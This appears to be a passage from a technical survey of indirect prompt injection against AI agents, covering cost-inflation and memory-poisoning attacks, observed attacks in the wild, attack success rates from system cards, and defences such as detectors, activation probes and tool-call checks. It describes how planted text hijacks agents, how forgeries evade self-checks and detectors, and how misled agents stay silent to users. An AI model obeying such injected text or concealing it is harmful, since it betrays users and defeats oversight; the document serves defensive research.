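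On average, the newer models entered 72.7% of the traps, about the same as the older models excluding Llama-3. But they made only 35.9% of their lookups inside traps, so they seem to have improved more at leaving traps than at avoiding them.

### Wasted money

A malicious tool can make an agent do a large amount of unnecessary work. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker runs an MCP server that does its job correctly but falsely reports that the job needs many more steps. The agent keeps calling the tool and writes a long request each time. The server finally returns the real result, so the user still gets the right answer.

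The attacker tries to make the model generate as many tokens as possible while still completing the task. Limiting the length of each reply gives little protection, because an agent that makes $n$ replies of up to $M$ tokens each can still generate $nM$ tokens. In the experiments, $M$ was 16,384, and many attacked queries used more than 60,000 tokens.

The researchers tested six models on 464 queries that each normally require a single tool. Mistral Large had the largest increase in output, from an average of 87 tokens per query to 57,255, a factor of 658. Seed-32B had the smallest, a factor of 65.5. The attack barely reduced accuracy. On one of the two sets of queries, Llama-3.3-70B answered 98.1% correctly without an attack. Under attack, it both generated far more tokens and answered correctly in 96.2% of cases.

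The factor of 658 is large partly because the ordinary query used only 87 tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for its current Fable model. At that price, the ordinary query would cost about a third of a cent and the inflated one $2.29. (The study did not test that model, and these figures leave out input tokens, which also increase.) The cost of one such query is minor, but a company whose agents make thousands a day would notice it. The attack also takes capacity from other users. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560, and single models' working memory on the graphics processors was up to 74% full.

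The researchers tested six older models, which they hosted themselves, in a simulator. They did not test commercial agents, which may stop a task after a certain number of calls or amount of spending. Ordinary filters on prompts and outputs seldom caught the attack, so limiting the total cost of a task is probably more reliable.

### Harm that continues after the session

Planted memories, like the one in ElizaOS, can do harm long after the session that created them. Promptfoo's *Hidden in Memory* summarises a study with the same title, in which outside content led assistants to store an invented fact about the user. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measured separately whether they saved the false memory, retrieved it and acted on it.

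All three steps have to succeed, so the chance that a planted memory does harm in a given later session is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If each of the three steps worked 80% of the time, the attack would succeed in about 51% of cases. CrAIBench measures only the last step's success rate, so its rates overstate the risk in a single session. However, a stored memory has another chance to work in each later session.

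### Whether the user finds out

Misled agents often don't mention what happened. In the tests of false error messages, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder never flagged an instruction they had obeyed. The cost attack is even harder to notice, because it raises the bill without making the answer wrong.

The security company Gray Swan designed a public competition with government institutes in Britain and the United States and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. The results give a good picture of what skilled attackers can do, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter such an attack.

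An agent that resists an attack may not tell the user about it. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a small test from June 2026, in which testers gave twelve consumer assistants a product page with hidden instructions and asked an innocent question about the product. One assistant obeyed the instructions, three warned the user, and at least eight did neither. Some of these eight or more may never have received the hidden text, and others may have ignored it. The user of such an assistant is safe this time but does not learn that the page is hostile, and may later open it with a more vulnerable assistant.

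### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers demonstrated the attacks on Tabstack and Claude for Chrome. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in a real product, but that alone does not show that anyone exploited it. Several actual attacks were observed in 2026.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These sites show that somebody is trying to steal money this way, but not that any agent has paid.

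Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March the company's threat researchers found scripts containing hidden instructions aimed at its AI detection systems. The scripts were on Workers, a Cloudflare platform where customers run their own code. The attackers wanted the detection systems, which judge whether code is malicious, to reach a false conclusion. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into material that agents read.

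The frequency of such attacks is harder to determine. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions planted in real webpages. They point out that site owners and ordinary contributors can plant them as well as adversaries, so the number of pages with hidden instructions does not show how many crimes occurred. The clearest evidence of theft comes from the malicious API routers, one of which emptied a researcher's test wallet.

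### How often current models are misled

The most detailed recent figures come from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the testing report that Anthropic published with the models in September 2026. (Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November.) Gray Swan ran the main test, using 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models in its competitions. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which a misled agent would do something irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying files or moving money.

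| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The figures are the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in the given number of attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan did the testing. The test conditions differed slightly. The Claude models ran without special protection against injection but with Anthropic's usual filters for dangerous requests, while the other companies' models ran as their public services provide them, with any extra safeguards those services included.

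Claude Opus 5.5 came out later the same month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. The model also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injection and 99.99% for resisting direct attacks. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, almost 3% of indirect attacks succeeded. PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, from Google's newest generation of models. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from finding weaknesses.

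Anthropic's 0.1% and OpenAI's 2.87% cannot be ranked against each other because they come from different attacks on different tasks. Either company could get a much higher or lower figure by changing the test.

### Attempts and attacker effort

Attackers succeed much more often when they can make repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026, operating a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. The first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

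It is not possible to calculate the second figure from the first. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, $p = 0.178$, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would pass 78.6% after about eight attempts and be close to 100% long before the 200th. The real rate rises more slowly because the attack succeeds right away in some cases and fails all 200 times in others. Reports therefore need to state the number of attempts behind a success rate, and readers can't safely convert that rate to a different number of attempts.

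Attacker effort matters even more. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded against models that reason before they act.

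| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

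The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.4% for one attempt with a ready-made attack, 2.68% with the earlier version of Shade and 90.93% with the stronger one. Edelman and colleagues, who allowed forged message boundaries, measured 29.7% on the same model with a different set of tasks. The lowest figure is for an attacker who reuses what worked elsewhere, and the highest is for one who has practised on the tasks in the test. Anthropic considers the second case highly permissive, because real attackers do not usually know the agent's exact set-up and risk being detected with each attempt. That argument is fair for a stranger who sends one email, but less so for someone who can install the same product and practise on it.

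Fixed collections of attacks also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September system card, the rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The later test also used Anthropic's filters, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference.

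### Tools and safeguards

Attack success rates also depend on the agent's environment. In the February results, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but attacks did succeed through a graphical interface. Gray Swan's benchmark showed the same order for Fable 5.1, with rates of 4.1% after 15 attempts for graphical interfaces, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. Shade's results showed the opposite order. Without probes, 0.07% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded through the graphical interface, while in coding 9.26% succeeded with the earlier attacker and 56.87% with the stronger one. The graphical test had only 14 scenarios. Its attacker was also trained separately, so the coding attackers may have been better. Either way, a low rate in one environment is weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

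Because of safeguards, a product may not always use the model it is named after. When one of Anthropic's filters detects a possible cybersecurity request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 is harder to mislead than the overall figure suggests, although the filter chose which requests to divert, and the rest may have contained attacks that were easier to resist. The overall figure is still the relevant one for users, because it describes the product as it runs. The cybersecurity filter had made the product easier to mislead, and Anthropic says it is working on this interaction.

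The most favourable result also depends on the test conditions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found no successful attack on browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Anthropic first generated its browser attacks by testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, according to its September card, so they were not designed to defeat newer models. They still succeeded against more recent models when the additional safeguards were off.

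A fair comparison between models would adapt the attack to each model and change one condition at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) sets out a method of this kind from a study of 14 models. Company system cards do part of this by reporting results with and without probes, but each company chooses its own attacks, so a buyer cannot compare two products from their cards alone.

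## Detecting injected content in text and in the model's activations

The probes in Anthropic's tests check each tool result before the model acts on it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) calls this kind of check a "tool-result boundary gate". In the mail and calendar assistant, a gate would check every email before it reached the model. The gate needs no change to the agent or the model, so it is among the easiest defences to install. It needs a method for detecting suspicious text and a rule for handling it.

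### How a gate works

The simplest gates use rules that check text for patterns typical of known attacks. They are fast, but they miss attacks that word the same request differently. Munirathinam tested the rules of an open-source tool, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attacks not used in its design. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler ones without such wording.

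Statistical tests check text for unusual properties, such as a sudden change in writing style that could mark where a second author began. Prompt-shield's version made no mistakes on a synthetic test set, but in a new set of 50 business documents it detected none of the 30 that contained injections.

Most current detectors are classifiers, usually small language models trained on labelled examples to give each text a score between 0 and 1. The detector flags every text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate (the share of injections flagged) but also the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts flagged).

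Once the gate has flagged a result, it can drop the text, stop the task and ask a person, or pass the text on with a warning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that takes the last approach. It scans webpages, files and command output, and if something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, it adds an instruction to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

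A third option is to quote the text by wrapping it in markers that identify it as data. A runtime can do this to every result without first detecting injected content, but the markers don't help much by themselves. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, Spotlighting, on the small model Qwen3-4B. Spotlighting lowered the average attack success rate on AgentDojo only from 33.29% to 29.14%.

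Blocking is more effective, but it also removes data that the agent needs. In the same study, Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, lowered the success rate of ChatInject's forged templates from 46.19% to 0.24%. But the agent finished the user's task in only 16.19% of those runs, compared with 31.90% with no defence. Blocking also lets an attacker disrupt the agent's work without hijacking the agent. For example, someone who can comment on a shared document could probably make the whole document unreadable to the agent by adding a comment that sets off the detector.

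### Three detectors on real tool results

Developers usually choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested whether those scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent. AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the results, which were therefore certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks in places where an outsider could write, such as a product name, and ran the same calls again. He labeled any result that changed as injected.

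The table shows three of the fifteen detectors he tested. BIPIA is an older benchmark of injections in emails, tables and programming answers.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged (AgentDojo) | Tasks affected (AgentDojo) | Injections caught (AgentDojo) | Injections caught (τ-bench) | Injections caught (BIPIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
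| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The first two columns use each detector's default threshold. For the other three columns, Liu set the threshold separately on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts.

A developer who relied on BIPIA would have chosen PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo at the same false positive rate. Across all the detectors, the BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 (1 would mean the same order). Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation for detection was only 0.28. For false positives it was 0.67, so a benchmark is a better guide to how often a detector will raise false alarms than to how many attacks it will catch.

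Liu's explanation is that a detector works on texts that have the same form as its training examples. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs and 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but the InjecAgent attacks appeared only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed the InjecAgent attacks inside τ-bench tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording evidently did not help PIGuard detect it inside a tool result. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on texts that resemble an agent's input, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

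PIGuard's false alarms were on ordinary text. For example, it gave the maximum score of 1.00 to an AgentDojo banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

He, Wang and colleagues report better results for PIGuard. In their tests on Qwen3-4B, it cut the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 33.29% to 3.33%. This is compatible with Liu's finding if they ran it at a lower threshold, where it would catch far more. With no attack, the agent completed 63.92% of its tasks with PIGuard and 61.86% without it, which is harder to reconcile with Liu's figure of 59.8% for the tasks PIGuard interferes with. One reason may be that losing a message like the password confirmation does no damage, because the password has already changed. Liu counts a task as affected if the gate flags any of its results, so his figure is best treated as an upper limit on the tasks lost. But if the gate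 stops and asks a person each time, all of those tasks would be interrupted.

Delay is a smaller problem. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured about 13 milliseconds per text for PIGuard and 12 for the first version of Prompt Guard in *PIShield*. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares newer and mostly larger guard models. It reports median delays from 14.3 milliseconds to 152.71 milliseconds, the latter for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, though these depend on the server. At these medians, checking twenty tool results would add about 0.3 to 3 seconds to an agent's task.

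A general language model can also act as the detector. Liu gave two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request along with each tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false positive rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best small classifier did.

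*BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that language models often follow injections they can detect. Fifteen models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of these the same model flagged the injection when asked only to classify the page. A separate check can therefore catch attacks that the agent misses during a task, even if both use the same model.

### When injections are rare

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but most of what an agent reads is harmless. Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool results, of which 100 contain an injection, and the detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 95 of the 100 injections. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 results, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

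$$P(\text{injection} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

so more than 99% of the alarms are false. If a person spent half a minute on each one, finding those 95 injections would take about 84 hours. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this, since it would add only five real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless result in 10,500.

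Existing tests are too small to establish a false-alarm rate that low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but even if these were a random sample, the true rate could still be about 1%. It flagged 0.7% of the larger set from τ-bench, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms per million results.

The figure of 100 injections in a million is an assumption, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. If one tool result in a hundred were hostile, as might happen to an agent that reads mail from strangers all day, about 49% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The right response to an alarm also depends on how common injections are. At the assumed rate, blocking every flagged result would discard more than a hundred harmless results for every injection stopped. A mistaken warning does much less harm, because the agent still has the data.

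### False facts without instructions

Everything so far concerns planted instructions. A false report that contains no instruction is much harder to detect from its text, and in one case it is impossible. Suppose an attacker controls the calendar tool and returns exactly the message that the tool gives when an entry really fails. If $x$ is that message, a detector that reads only the text must treat both cases alike:

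$$P(\text{flag} \mid x,\ \text{report false}) = P(\text{flag} \mid x,\ \text{report true})$$

Any threshold that catches the false error will also flag every genuine error with the same wording. More training data cannot help, because the errors differ only in the state of the calendar.

Most false statements are not worded exactly like true ones, so in principle a detector could find some of them by their style, but developers don't train detectors to do this. Zou and colleagues say that their method, PIShield, relies on the injected content being an instruction. They made their contaminated examples by inserting instructions into clean text, much of it from Wikipedia, so a passage that states a false date looks like a clean example. In one of their tests, the inserted text told the model to give a particular wrong answer, and PIShield missed at most 2% of these insertions. They did not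 test passages that merely asserted the wrong answer, although such passages misled the agents in the POTEMKIN experiments.

Even among injected instructions, detectors catch some kinds better than others. Every attack in AgentDojo is an instruction to take an action with consequences, such as making a payment. Liu found that injected instructions to do an unrelated task got past every detection approach that had not been trained on similar examples.

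### Attackers who know the detector

Liu describes his detection rates as upper bounds because he used fixed attacks from public benchmarks. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can keep changing the text until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks of this kind to test twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and most of the defences failed. Munirathinam also cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences.

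Munirathinam found the same weakness in his own work. One of prompt-shield's detectors, which compares text with known attacks while allowing for synonyms, caught 19 of 20 attacks at first but none of 20 after the attacker adapted to how it worked. A different detector failed in the same way, but the full set of detectors still caught all 20 of the attacks adapted to that detector. This is some evidence for combining methods, although the attacker had adapted to only one of them.

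Training on a larger set of successful attacks does not necessarily make a model harder to hijack. He, Wang and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on agents rather than separate detectors. They ran two automated attack programs against Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies on three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. Its worst result was a 47.5% attack success rate, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

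The researchers repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model, and the larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four settings. But each rate comes from only 40 pairs of tasks. The largest gap is 19 successful attacks against 11, and the other three are only one or two attacks. The 40 pairs were also unusually difficult. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, points out that the researchers picked them because simple attacks had already worked on them. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse.

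He, Wang and colleagues blame the attack programs' repetition of the same techniques. An attack program is rewarded for succeeding, so once it has found a technique that works, training puts little pressure on it to find another. RL-Hammer and PISmith both included a measure to encourage variety, but it compared wording, which can change while the technique stays the same. To measure variety of technique instead, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring techniques, and scored how well that list explained unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, both programs' scores stopped improving early, with RL-Hammer's levelling off at about 0.20 out of 1.

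They then built a program that is also rewarded for techniques missing from the list. Its score reached about 0.60, and training on its attacks gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings, between 2.5% and 20.0%. It also found more attacks than either of the others, so variety may not be the only reason. The lesson probably applies to detectors, since they are also trained on collections of attacks, and Liu's results show how closely they can depend on what those collections look like.

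### Reading the model's activations

A text classifier has to guess how the agent's model will understand a passage. Another approach is to look inside the model while it reads. Each layer of a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model already computes $h$ when it processes the text, so the probe adds almost no computation.

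In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used a probe to detect what they call task drift, a change in what the model takes its task to be. Their system, TaskTracker, records the activations at the last token twice, once after the model has read only the user's request and once after it has also read the outside data. The probe receives the difference:

$$\Delta = h(\text{request and data}) - h(\text{request})$$

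Reading an email that contains only the details of a meeting should leave the model's task unchanged. If the email also contains a second request, the difference between the model's activations before and after reading it should reveal that request.

The probes were trained on harmless added requests, such as trivia questions, and tested on jailbreaks and malicious instructions. Their performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen poisoned text a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The best probes reached at least 0.99 on all six models tested, which included Mistral 7B and Llama-3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all six.

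One experiment suggests that the probe was not just reacting to questions. It compared texts that asked the model to answer a question with texts in which the same question was a natural part of the prose. On the small model Phi-3, a probe scored 0.577 on an early layer and 0.997 on a later one, so the later activations distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that is just part of the text. A variant of the method gave similar signals whether or not the model followed the instruction. This kind of detector therefore responds to instructions that register in the model's activations, and will also raise alarms about attacks that would have failed.

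PIShield is a simpler method that runs the model on the outside text without the user's request and applies a linear classifier to the activations at the last token. Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on 20,000 examples, half of them contaminated, and chose the layer that best separated contaminated examples from clean ones. No layer worked well in a version of the model without instruction tuning, which suggests that the signal comes from learning to follow instructions. The table gives their averages for PIShield and five other methods.

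| Method | False positives | Missed injections | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.033 |
| TaskTracker | 27.4% | 31.7% | 0.519 |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 40.3% | 8.7% | 0.012 |
| PIGuard | 0.7% | 70.2% | 0.013 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 10.4% | 0.753 |
| PromptArmor | 1.3% | 45.9% | 1.044 |

Despite its high AUC, TaskTracker flagged 86% and 71% of the clean texts in two sets of long documents. AUC measures only whether poisoned texts score higher than clean ones from the same test, and a threshold that suits short paragraphs can be badly wrong for long documents.

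PIShield's own figures call for the same caution. PIGuard flagged 0.7% of the clean texts in this test but 29.5% of Liu's AgentDojo results, so a low rate on ordinary documents does not guarantee a low rate on tool results. In the example with a million tool results, a rate of 0.5% would still mean about 5,000 false alarms. Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions, which are most of what an agent reads when it installs software.

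The PIShield paper reports that the detector missed no more than 2% of attacks by an attacker who could see inside both the detector and the agent's model. The paper suggests that an injection cannot easily steer the model without also showing up in its activations. This is plausible, but the test used only one attack method, with 100 rounds of refinement. Other published defences have later been broken, which is a reason to wait for independent tests.

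### Probes in a commercial model

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives earlier results for the company's probes, which are linear according to Edelman and colleagues. In 40 coding scenarios against Gray Swan's automated attacker, when the model reasoned before acting, the probes reduced the share of successful attack attempts from 0.56% to 0.18%. They also reduced the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt from 13 to 4.

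The probes helped some models more than others. The same test on Claude Mythos 5 showed almost no change, from 0.45% to 0.41%. In the September tests with the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attacks by 80% on Opus 5 but only 19% on Claude Sonnet 5. The July results also give no false positive rate for the probes, so an outsider can't tell how many harmless results they flag.

### Comparing roles

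The detectors described so far classify text as malicious or not, but the correct label isn't available while the agent is running. Edelman and colleagues noticed that role spoofing is different, because the runtime has a record of which messages came from the user. The detector only has to identify the role the model has assigned to each passage, which they call the model's belief, and compare it with that record.

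The first detection method tried was to have the user quote a passage from a conversation the model had read and ask who had sent it. This worked perfectly at first on the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Neither model attributed any part of a tool result to someone else in 1,000 clean conversations, and both always did in 1,000 conversations with successful forgeries.

But the question goes to the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. When the forged text also included instructions on how to answer questions about who had sent it, this check caught none of the forgeries on Gemma and 25.0% on Qwen. The check is also slow, because the model has to answer a question about each passage. For these reasons, a linear probe replaced the question. The probe reads the activations directly and does not depend on the model's answers. It caught 100% of the same altered forgeries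 on both models.

Ye and colleagues had trained role probes on single messages to study how models confuse speakers, but left open whether the probes could serve as detectors. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations. Each conversation uses the model's real chat template, with genuine special tokens and a plausible order of turns, but every message is a random sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, typically about forty tokens long. The probe learns to tell tokens inside tool results from tokens inside user and assistant messages, using the activations from every layer. The researchers trained each probe on 86,650 of these conversations, none of which contained an injection.

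Training the probe on random text unexpectedly worked better than training it on real text. This is probably because real tool results have recognisable formats, so a probe trained on them can learn to detect those formats instead of finding where the model represents the speaker. Random tokens have no recognisable style, so the two groups of training examples differ only in the role that the template gives them.

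When the agent runs, the probe gives each token $i$ in a tool result $m$ a probability, $p_{\text{tool}}(h_i)$, that it belongs to a tool. The score of the whole result is

$$s(m) = \max_{i \in m}\big(1 - p_{\text{tool}}(h_i)\big)$$

and the detector flags the result if $s(m)$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose a stranger's email begins with ordinary text and then imitates a request from the user. The score stays low through the first part and rises where the model begins to treat the words as the user's. Because the formula takes the highest value and not the average, the stranger cannot hide the forgery by surrounding it with harmless text. The scores also show an investigator where the forged part begins.

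The researchers tested the probes on 2,156 clean runs and conversations and several thousand injected ones, from AgentDojo and their own testbed. The injected runs used seven kinds of forgery, from pure imitation of the user's style to complete copies of the chat template. The researchers kept only injections that had misled the model at least once in eight tries, reasoning that the model can handle the others by itself. On both models, the probes detected more than 99% of the remaining injections with no false positives.

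Three other kinds of probe did worse at false positive rates between 0 and 1%. One was the best of more than a hundred configurations modelled on Ye and colleagues' method. The other two were trained directly on examples of injections, and the weaker of them was trained only on imitations of style. This agrees with the earlier fine-tuning results, in which training against one kind of cue gave little or no protection against the other.

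Finding no false alarms in 2,156 clean examples is impressive, but it doesn't rule out a true rate of up to about 0.2%, or as many as 1,700 to 2,000 false alarms in a million tool results. The researchers also got this result by choosing the best threshold on the test data. They later fixed a threshold and applied it to the 1,000 clean conversations from the questioning experiment, where it again raised no false alarms.

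The probes had not been trained on the forgeries in the test, but nobody had designed those forgeries to evade the probes. Evasion might be difficult, because an attacker has to make the model treat the text as the user's, which is what the probe measures. It may still be possible, since the probe computes a single weighted sum of the activations and the model's behaviour could depend on other parts of them.

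The method also requires access to the model's activations. The company that runs a model has this access, as does anyone running an open-weight model, but a developer who only exchanges text with a hosted model does not. PIShield avoids this problem by processing the text with a separate open model. That approach would be less useful for role probes, because models differ in the cues they use to identify the speaker, so a forgery that works on one may not work on another.

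Finally, a role probe catches only role spoofing. If Dana's email contains a planted request and the model follows it while correctly treating it as part of an email, there is no mismatch with the runtime's record. The same is true of a false calendar error, because it does come from the calendar tool. The comparison also depends on the runtime's record being right. If someone has added a forged user message to a saved transcript, the runtime and the model will both wrongly attribute it to the user.

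## Checking each tool call against the user's request

Text classifiers and activation probes examine what the agent reads, while other defences compare each proposed tool call with what the user authorised.

Checking each tool call against the user's request changes how a defence treats instructions in outside text. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. A detector that looks for instructions in emails should flag this message, yet the agent has to follow it to do what the user asked.

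### What counts as a violation

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), published in August, gives a formal definition. Let $U$ be the user's request, $X_{<t}$ the calls and results so far, and $c_t = (\tau_t, \theta_t)$ the call that the agent proposes at step $t$, where $\tau_t$ is the tool and $\theta_t$ its arguments. Then

$$\text{Violation}_t \triangleq \text{Execute}(c_t) \land \neg\,\text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid X_{<t})$$

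A violation is a tool call that runs even though the user's request, together with the legitimate steps taken so far, does not permit it. Suppose the user asks for a calendar entry based on Dana's email, which contains the meeting details and a planted request to forward the mailbox. Forwarding the mailbox would be a violation. Reading the planted request would not be, and neither would proposing to forward the mailbox if the runtime blocks the call. Creating the calendar entry with the time and room from the email is also allowed, because the user asked for it, even though the email influenced the call.

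Outside text can therefore fill in the details of a task, but it cannot add a new action, recipient or permission. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent may take the file's identifier from a search result, but it may not send a second copy to an address in that result. The definition excludes cases where the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, because the user has then handed over the decision.

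A program cannot evaluate $\text{Permitted}_U$ directly, because nobody writes down everything that a request allows. Each defence has to use a measurable substitute.

### Rerunning the step with the suspect text removed

AgentSentry, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether the agent would propose the same call without the suspect passage. When a tool result arrives, the runtime saves a snapshot and runs the model up to four times without executing any calls it proposes.

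1. The model receives the user's request and Dana's email as it arrived. Suppose it proposes to forward the mailbox.
2. The runtime replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the email tries to direct the agent. The model quotes any passage that does and names the call that the passage would lead to.
3. The runtime deletes the quoted passages and asks the fixed question again.
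4. The model receives the user's real request with the cleaned email, and now proposes the calendar entry.

The main score keeps the user's request fixed and compares the two versions of the email:

$$S = \hat{p}(a \mid \text{request, original email}) - \hat{p}(a \mid \text{request, cleaned email})$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of reruns in which the model proposes exactly the call $a$, with the same tool and arguments. The experiments used one rerun per condition, so each share was 0 or 1. Forwarding the mailbox scores $1 - 0 = 1$, because the model no longer proposes it once the planted passage is removed. The calendar entry would score $1 - 1 = 0$, because the meeting details are still in the cleaned email. AgentSentry raises an alarm if the score is positive and the planted call also disappears between the two runs with the fixed question. It also looks for gradual changes over three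 tool results. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned email.

Zhang and colleagues ran 949 AgentDojo attacks on each of three older models. The attack rates in the table are averages over three kinds of injection.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentSentry | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
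| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% | 0% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 0% | 85.6% | 80.4% |

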